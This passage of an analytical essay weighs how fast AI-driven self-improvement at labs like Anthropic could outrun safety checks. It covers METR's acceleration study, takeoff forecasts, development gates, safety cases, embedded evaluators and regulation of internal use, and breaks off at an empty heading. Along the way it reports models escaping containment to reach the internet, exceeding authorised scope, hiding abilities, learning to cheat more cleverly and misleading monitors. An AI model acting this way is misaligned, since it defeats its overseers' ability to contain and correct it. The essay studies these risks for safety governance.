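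Another weakness of the AECI is that it consists of tasks that a computer or another model can mark, so progress on messier work, where it is unclear what a good answer is, may have sped up less. The index can also miss progress. When Anthropic assessed its unreleased Model 2 in the summer, the model led by only 1.5 points on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and left out many general skills. A company that trained models mainly to do AI research could therefore speed up a self-improvement loop with little sign of it in a general index.

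### AI or computing power

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having caused a doubling.

Training compute is only part of what a company uses, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR ruled out the wrong kind of computing power. If AI helps researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test the ideas on. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula:

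1. Suppose AI makes research labour K times as productive.
2. If the cost of extra chips stays the same, the company does best by also using K times as much computing power for research.
3. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K.
4. Measured in doublings, 55% of this comes directly from AI's work and 45% from the extra chips.

Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI gives 44% to AI and 36% to research computing power, with the other 20% unexplained. If the overall pace doubled, AI's direct contribution would have made progress about 1.36 times as fast (2^0.44), compared with 1.74 times (2^0.8) if AI accounted for the full 80%.

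Tadepalli inferred the number of extra chips from what a sensible company would do, without seeing how many Anthropic used. The split also changes if chips get more expensive as the company takes more of them from training and customers. AI's share would rise to 80% if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have responded slowly, because developers constantly watch how they divide their chips. One researcher told METR that ideas and computing power, and no longer code, were holding up their work, which supports the view that extra chips would be valuable. METR saw far more internal data than Tadepalli, but Anthropic redacted so much of it that outsiders can't tell how well METR allowed for the extra chips.

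The two explanations overlap. Anthropic may have bought or reassigned chips because AI had made its researchers faster, and the extra chips might have been much less useful without AI. The distinction matters because a self-improvement loop running on a fixed number of chips would benefit only from AI's direct contribution. Tadepalli also thinks the distinction strengthens the case for regulating the computing power that companies use for research.

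Kwa's estimate does not settle the question either. An uplift of 2.5 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast if research computing power stayed on its old trend, and 2.5 times as fast if computing power rose in step with the uplift. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both figures.

Anthropic could do much to separate the causes by publishing how much computing power its experiments used each month, even as an index rather than in absolute amounts. If that had grown no faster since October 2025 than before, extra chips could not explain the acceleration. If it had grown much faster, the company would still need a controlled comparison. It could give similar research projects the same number of chips and randomly assign some teams its newest model and others a model from a year earlier. Researchers who refuse to work without AI might accept an older version. The company could then keep the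 model the same and vary the number of chips. Independent judges would have to compare the findings, since counting experiments would reward teams for running more of them. Such trials would slow a company's research, so a developer racing its competitors is unlikely to run them for long unless someone requires it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, so the difference between slightly under and slightly over a doubling carries more weight than the evidence can support. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this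 estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November study and Anthropic's policy together and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

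Anthropic told investors in November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. This is a notable change from September, but the disclosure is not a measurement. A company selling shares has legal reasons to warn of anything that might soon happen and a commercial reason to tell investors its research is moving quickly. McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's own analysis and its position relative to the threshold. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

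A doubling of the pace could meet Anthropic's threshold even if AI caused only part of it, depending on how strictly the company interprets "attributable". AI's part is a speedup of about 1.74 times using METR's 80% figure and 1.36 times using Tadepalli's figures. Both are less than a doubling, although METR's uncertainty range includes one.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good. The test scores and the interviews both indicate a speed-up, and an outside group with unusual access was persuaded, though some of its staff disagreed. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and the gains may not extend far beyond tasks whose answers a machine can check. Other developers may be moving at quite different speeds.

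Showing that the acceleration sustains itself would take much stronger evidence, because Anthropic was free to add staff and chips while its pace doubled. The figure of 1.9 is also an average over about a year, so a company whose pace doubled in late 2025 and then stayed level would have much the same figure as one whose pace was still rising. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had recently risen further, which a strengthening feedback loop would cause, but a few months of data from a handful of models cannot show that the rise will continue.

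Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on Epoch AI's index was adding about 9% to research productivity. A self-sustaining loop would need about 15%. METR's study does not replace either number. If the engineers' reports of a 12-fold gain were accurate, the gain per point would be far higher than 9%, but METR gave those reports very little weight.

METR saw no major shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is substantially speeding up at least one leading developer, while people still make the most important contributions. From all causes together, that developer's pace has probably increased by between one third and two times its old pace. Nobody has shown that its research would keep accelerating if it stopped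 adding staff and chips.

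## Comparing the time to danger with the time to verify

An AI would become dangerous before a check of a few weeks was finished only in a very fast takeoff, but ordinary progress would be fast enough if verification took years. At the pace of late 2026, a check of two or three months would probably still finish in time. These results come from dividing the capability an AI still has to gain before it is dangerous by the speed at which it improves, so they apply only to danger levels that models have not already reached.

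### How fast progress must be to outrun a check

Nobody knows how far existing models are from being able to overpower all opposition, so a worked example has to assume a distance. This one uses the 17-point gap on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167, September 2026). No one has shown that a model becomes dangerous after gaining 17 points, but the gain is substantial, since Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

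The normal pace since 2024 has been about 15 points a year. If G is the gap in points and T is the length of the check in days, an AI crosses the gap before the check ends only if it improves at more than

(G / 15) × (365 / T)

times the normal pace.

| Length of check | Points a year needed to outrun it | Multiple of the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 443 | 30 |
| 60 days | 103 | 7 |
| 90 days | 69 | 4.6 |
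| 1 year | 17 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 3.4 | 0.2 |

Crossing the gap takes about 14 months at the normal pace and about seven at twice that pace, which is roughly where METR put Anthropic in October 2026. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the normal pace gives from ten and a half months down to four and a half. The conversion is approximate because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and used Anthropic's version of the index.

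A developer's own check of a few weeks would therefore finish well before the AI became dangerous. An outside investigation of two or three months would leave less time to spare, but would finish first even if AI progress ran at twice its normal pace. Five years of verification would finish in time only if progress slowed to less than a quarter of its normal pace.

Five years is only a guess at how long strict verification would take. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a much weaker standard could also take years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years.

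### Three cases

Suppose also that a company's staff take three weeks to notice that a loop is running too fast and another week to decide what to do and stop it. Three weeks may be optimistic, given that Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins. If a check finds bad goals, the staff need only the week to decide what to do and stop the loop.

In the gradual case, AI keeps improving at the normal pace. In the intermediate case, it improves two to five times as fast. The third case is a software-driven explosion, as modeled by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought. They assume that software doubled in efficiency every three months before AI took over the research, and that software accounted for half of all progress. On those assumptions, 17 points equals about nine doublings. With their median values, the first doubling takes 11 days and all nine take about three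 months. With the fastest value from each range, the first takes less than three days and all nine take about ten days. With the slowest values, all nine take more than two years, which is longer than under ordinary progress because the company gets no new chips in the model.

In the table, a check is in time if both the check and a one-week shutdown finish before the AI crosses the gap.

| Case | Time to danger | 14-day check | 90-day check | 5-year verification | Staff can halt it in 4 weeks |
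|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 14 months | In time | In time | Too late | Yes |
| Twice the normal pace | 7 months | In time | In time | Too late | Yes |
| Five times the normal pace | 83 days | In time | Two weeks too late | Too late | Yes |
| Software explosion, median values | About 3 months | In time | Borderline | Too late | Yes |
| Software explosion, fastest values | About 10 days | Too late | Too late | Too late | No |

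Over a gap this small, the median explosion is hardly different from a steady fivefold speed-up, because progress accelerates so slowly after the initial jump in speed. Only the fastest explosion is too fast for both the two-week check and the staff, and it requires the most extreme value for every input. It also begins only after AI research is fully automated.

In the fivefold case, how people find out about the speed-up matters as much as how quickly they act. Staff who notice it in three weeks can halt the loop with almost two months to spare. If the company waits for an outside investigation that takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, and then takes a week to act, it halts the loop on day 84, one day too late.

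The first three rows assume a steady pace, which may be unrealistic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs. If those grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
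2. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after some months the gain has to be larger still. Cotra guesses about tenfold.

On this argument, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace. Kwa estimated researcher uplift at only 2.5. Either his estimate was much too low, or much of the speedup came from something other than AI's labour, such as the extra research chips that Tadepalli suspects. If the estimate was too low, the pace could soon rise much further, but if chips caused much of the speedup, the pace will depend on how many more the company can get.

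Suppose that the pace starts at twice normal and doubles every six months (an invented rate). An AI would then cover the first 17 points in five months, the next 17 in a little over three months, and the 17 after that in about ten weeks. A 90-day check would finish comfortably within the first period but too late in the third.

### Which assumption changes the result most

The gap could easily be half or twice as large. The starting point could also be wrong, because developers have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. If a developer's best internal model is five points ahead of the one outsiders use as the starting point, only 12 of the 17 points remain. The table shows how fast an AI would have to improve, as a multiple of the normal pace, to close the gap before each check is finished.

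| Points to cross | 14 days | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (half the gap) | 15 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 (five points already gained) | 21 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 17 | 30 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 34 (twice the gap) | 59 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

At twice the normal pace, a 90-day check finishes in time in every row, while five years of verification never does. A one-year check finishes in time only if the AI has 34 points to cross, so it is the only one whose result depends on the gap. The standard of verification therefore affects the result most. The pace has the second-largest effect, because raising it from two to five times normal makes the 90-day check too slow in three of the four rows. Using Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 14 points a year instead of 15 changes every figure by only about 7%.

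Starting the check early also helps a great deal. If auditors complete 60 days of a 90-day check before launch, an AI that must gain 17 points to become dangerous has to improve at 14 times the normal pace, rather than 4.6 times, to get there before the check ends.

### Forecasts of takeoff length

The AI Futures Project forecasts takeoff using milestones instead of index points. An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher makes all the company's human researchers obsolete. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and a superintelligence is much better than any of them. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027.

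The group's later forecasts were slower. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. On those figures, if verification began when AI automated coding, superintelligence would have about a 30% chance of arriving before a one-year verification finished and a 60% chance of arriving before a three-year one did. Lifland had raised both figures from the model's own results of 26% and 43%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

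Takeoff in that model depends mainly on how quickly AI gains research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In its median case, better taste alone does not produce an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. The model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the group had expected in *AI 2027*. Forethought estimated a chance of about 20% from its own model.

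Events in 2026 moved the group's forecasts back towards its original scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July the figure looked more like 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the three forecasters reported little further change and somewhat more confidence (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

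Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. The most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7 times, as METR's figures implied. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35–65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If the top-expert-dominating AI follows the superhuman AI researcher within a few months, an outside investigation that starts when the first arrives might only just finish in time.

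Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues tried gave dates in 2027. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave a date late in the year. Keeping only the simulations that matched METR's speed-up gave February. The latest date, mid-2028, came from extrapolating what staff reported about their own productivity. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on about a year of data from one company.

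Small changes in assumptions also move these dates a long way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one number in the AI Futures Model, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the predicted date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The model has 33 adjustable numbers, compared with eight in METR's alternative.

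*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), posted on LessWrong, describes a variant of the November model that separates two kinds of judgement. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally quickly, the variant gives a top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast at the second, the date is February 2029. The slower improvement adds 20 months, enough time to finish a year-long check.

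Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step of the forecast. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings can't show how quickly an AI that excels at this research would come to match experts in everything else. Matching them may require data from outside AI research that takes a long time to collect. This is a good objection if the danger level is the ability to overpower all opposition, but it gives little reassurance if the level is the ability to do AI research without people.

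Other observers' forecasts also differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine also reports that most people in the field still expect such extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Most of these forecasts leave ample time for a check that takes several months, but hardly any leave enough for verification that takes many years.

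### Where the arithmetic fails

An AI could gain a dangerous ability with little change in its index score, much as Anthropic's Model 2 became better at replacing researchers. If the danger comes from one narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software, a model might become dangerous after gaining only a small part of the 17 points.

The index can also overstate progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark forecasts with data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If dangerous abilities resemble this work, which is messier than benchmark tasks, the time to danger is longer than the index suggests. Anthropic, the company with the best evidence of acceleration, has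 not released comparable data, so the finding may not apply to it.

If a model hides some of its abilities, the gap looks larger than it is. If it hides five points' worth, the real gap is 12 points rather than 17, as in the example of the unreleased model, but here even the developer doesn't know. The staff would probably also take longer than three weeks to notice a speed-up. Training a model not to cheat may not solve this. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet.

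People might also lose the ability to stop an AI well before it reaches the chosen danger level. Zvi distinguishes the time until an AI has some capability from the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. An AI that has copied itself to hidden computers could be past that point months before it could overpower anyone. Stopping the AI therefore has to take less time than the AI needs to reach that point.

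Finally, a model may already be past the danger level when verification begins. Anthropic's 15 July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and METR's review of them appeared 113 days after that date. At twice the normal pace, a developer gains about nine points in that time, more than half the gap. If the models had crossed the threshold and it had marked real danger, any check that began on 15 July would have been too late. Developers are arguably already in this position with cyberattacks, so only a check completed before launch would help.

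## Making each stage depend on a safety test

If a model may already be dangerous when a check begins, the developer must finish the check before giving the model another chance to do harm. A gate is a point where development must stop until a stated condition is met. Developers can put gates before and during training, before staff use a model, before it works on its successor, and before release. The gate before release is the most developed, but a self-improvement loop can run entirely inside a company without reaching it.

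### Growing a system in small steps

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue that nobody can prove a general AI safe in advance, because its behaviour will depend on what it learns as well as on its design. They expect any such AI to start in a relatively harmless, baby-like state, with little knowledge and only the hardware people give it. Its developers can then choose what to teach it, study how it behaves, and let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with. At that stage, they should easily be able to see whether the AI is radically improving itself or acquiring resources. The paper adds that even in the most extreme predictions, an AI doesn't go from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene.

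Language models only partly fit this picture. A model is weak early in its training, but by the time anyone can usefully test it, it has learned from a large part of the internet. The steps between generations can also be large. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better than its predecessor at breaking through OpenAI's test barriers.

A stricter version of the idea uses proofs. Developers would build an AI that cannot rewrite its own code, prove that its goals are acceptable, and only then switch it on. They would ask it to design a more capable successor and prove that the successor's goals are acceptable too. If the proof was sound, they would build the successor and repeat the process. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for working out how a program will behave, but a designer can still write a program and its proof together. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one.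 Nobody can yet write such a proof about a language model, so in practice each version would have to pass tests and audits instead.

One objection is that a capable AI may improve itself without being asked. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to seek it. Forbidding it to change its own code may not be enough, since it could still improve its stored data and methods or write a separate, better program. In 2026 the largest improvements still require training runs on thousands of chips, which a company can track, but small improvements are harder to notice.

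Passing the test at one stage does not show that the next version will be safe. A weak model may behave well only because it has little opportunity to do anything else. Even without deception, the chance of having missed an error grows with each generation. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has an independent 5% chance of having bad goals that the test misses. After ten generations, the chance that at least one such model got through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Small steps help only if the tests are very good or if people can still correct a mistake several generations later.

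### From the training run to release

Before a large training run, there is no new model to test, so the evidence has to come from earlier models and from the preparations for the run, such as whether the training data reward cheating and whether the computers can contain what the run produces. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review this evidence and that each be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. All of them work for the company that wants the model, and some lead the research. To address this, OpenAI proposes to hold the managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety and for the response to any incident, and to make this part of their performance reviews.

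During the run, developers can test partly trained versions of the model and watch what its agents do. OpenAI recommends live monitoring that catches nearly all misbehaviour and sends urgent alerts to a person on call, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a rate at which training must stop. This is sensible because a model that recognises tests makes every later safety test less reliable.

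OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. It is part of the computing infrastructure, so research teams do not each have to build their own off switch. But it acts only after somebody gives the order, so it would not shorten the weeks that staff needed in the earlier example to notice a problem and decide what to do.

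OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances. During research, the company relies heavily on confinement and gives models in frontier training no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the internet, their messages and the company's code, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. The review before internal deployment determines whether employees may use the model for practical work, and a model that fails should stay in the research stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may look at these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but OpenAI does not commit to involving either every time.

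The safety test before a model works on its successor matters most for a launch, and it is the least developed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that companies have a strong incentive to let capable agents automate their work. There is also no obvious moment to apply the test, because once employees have a new model, some of them will use it to write research code, and work on the next model will have begun without anyone deciding to start it. To enforce the test, a company would have to treat research on future models as a separate use that needs its own permission.

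Anthropic's 2025 policy included a rudimentary safety test. According to the comparison in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, internal safety councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

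If a model fails a safety test after it has contributed to its successor, switching it off is not enough. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers be able to trace everything a model was used for, including the training data it generated and the answers it graded. They could then remove its influence from later models. That is realistic for a single dataset, but would be much harder if the model had helped make thousands of small research decisions.

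The process is clearer at release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI's staff write one report on what the model can do and another on whether the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and the board's committee oversees the decision. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

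For a self-improvement loop, though, a test at release comes late. If AI advanced at twice the normal pace, its progress during three months of internal use before release would cover nearly half of the 17-point gap in the earlier example, and the model would have contributed to much of that progress.

### What the company policies trigger

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to particular safeguards if a model acquires them. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and by 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, its original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to stop developing more capable models until it could.

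Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, and the new policy relies on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Several developers are close to one another in capability, so a pause that depends on a significant lead is unlikely, even though companies are most tempted to skip a check when the race is close.

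The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. That can be true, as in the earlier example of two rivals, but the developer is relying on its own estimates of its rivals, and it has a commercial interest in thinking them reckless. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition is much vaguer than a capability threshold, and Anthropic alone would judge whether it had been met.

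OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at two main capability levels. If a model reaches High in any area the framework tracks, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Only the Critical level applies to a self-improvement loop that stays inside the company, and that level is reached only once AI can do the research by itself or has already sped it up fivefold for months. A company could therefore get most of the way to fully automating its research before its own policy required any safeguards on development.

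In 2026, OpenAI instead paused work after incidents. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

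These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop, and that the pause can be short. At the normal pace of progress, Epoch AI's index rises by about half a point in 11 days. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI still cites the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. The pauses are weaker evidence that the gates work, because in both cases a model had got past a barrier before the company stopped.

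### What a safety case must contain

In other industries, the operator of a dangerous system must make a safety case before using it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries, and OpenAI cites aviation and nuclear power as examples of such industries. A list of test results is not a safety case, because the reader still has to work out what the results establish.

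A useful safety case has to contain at least four things.

- A scope: which model, with what access, doing what work, for how long.
- A claim precise enough to be false, such as that the chance of the model gaining unauthorised internet access during the run is below a stated figure.
- An argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough.
- Evidence for each of the smaller claims, along with the reasons it might be wrong.

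The developer can argue that the model is not capable of the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model's goals are good enough that it would not try. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. The third is the hardest to support because it requires verifying the model's goals, which nobody can yet do rigorously. In 2026, developers therefore rely mostly on the argument about safeguards.

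A safety case that relies on several safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a model would escape its confinement in 1% of attempts and a monitor would miss 5% of escapes (both figures are invented). If the failures are unrelated, an escape goes unnoticed in 0.05% of attempts. If whatever breaks the confinement always defeats the monitor too, the figure is 1%, twenty times higher. Failures can be related, as in the Mythos 5 incident, where the reasoning that misled the model would also have misled the monitors that read it. A safety case that multiplied the two figures without considering this would seriously underestimate the risk, even though it looked rigorous.

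OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover how to train the model, contain it and monitor it:

- Developers should clean the training data with agents and by hand, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks.
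- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that merely looks good.
- Teams should attack their own containment using partly trained versions of the model, after checking that this is itself safe.
- Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can later alter.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. An aircraft engineer can test a wing to destruction and know that the next wing will be much the same, but the next AI model may differ in ways that affect its safety. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A company could follow them, finish the training run safely, and then use the resulting model to develop its successor without making any further case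 for safety.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says it is extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important kinds of threat or failed to reveal everything a model could do. Evaluators can partly compensate by using resources an attacker would lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. A safety case that relies on this advantage must also show that nobody can steal the weights, because a thief could remove the safety training too. The greatest difficulty for a self-improvement loop is that the developer would need a new safety case for each generation.

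### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check a safety case only if they can see the evidence. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026 and has begun to do so, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the task, the organisations can see partly trained models, source code,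 training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible.

This access covers training and internal use, which public tests of released models don't reach. However, Zvi thinks developers have not delivered the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). As ITPro describes the agreements, evaluators get material to examine and report on, but no power to stop a run. If an evaluator finds a serious problem, a manager at the company still decides what to do. The evaluator's main influence is the prospect of publishing the finding, and the heavy redactions in METR's study of Anthropic show that this influence is limited.

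### Whether the law reaches internal use

A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not stop a launch. The table compares the main legal measures on that point and gives their status at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Does it reach internal use? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly not. Its rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider puts a model on the European market | In force, with rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
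| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Partly. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Partly. Its final version follows California's law closely | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Partly. Companies agree to internal controls and outside assessment | Signed on 29 September 2026, but voluntary and unenforceable |
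| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes. It would stop development itself | A bill introduced in September 2026 and not passed |

The European delay that took effect in July does not change much here, because it concerns AI in high-risk uses such as hiring. OpenAI reads the European and Californian rules narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both, covers externally deployed models, and includes internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. That covers one important danger of a self-improvement loop, but not the danger that the loop moves faster than verification while the model does exactly what its developers ask.

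California's law makes developers assess and disclose such risks, but gives the state no power to approve or refuse a training run. A developer could report that its unverified model was doing most of its research, and then continue. The state can still act after something goes wrong. According to ITPro, it has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Illinois has added a law on audits, which could check whether a developer's disclosures are true. An audit would be relevant to a launch only if the auditors could examine models that the company uses but has not released.

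The White House accord covers more of the process, but it has no legal force, and any of the six companies that signed it can withdraw. It has had some effect, since OpenAI says its agreements with outside evaluators help to meet its commitments under the accord.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a temporary pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders argues that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not merely ease off (Common Dreams, 2026). Their bill is the only measure in the table that would make it illegal to start a loop aimed at superintelligence. It would need a workable definition of superintelligence, and it could prevent such a loop only if officials could detect one inside a company. The bill expires when the present Congress ends in early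 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further than disclosure but stop short of a ban. In June, he had compared AI models to aircraft and called for compulsory tests, with the power to block or reverse a release. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the November proposals would extend risk assessments to internal training and use, and have government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out the tests. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. The proposals are not yet a bill, but of those discussed here, they come closest to what a launch requires.

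OpenAI has proposed a similar principle but is much less definite about how it would work in law. On the same day, it said that each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient, starting with their ability to monitor the model reliably. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play. In September, OpenAI had said that its suggested international standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

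### How gates fail

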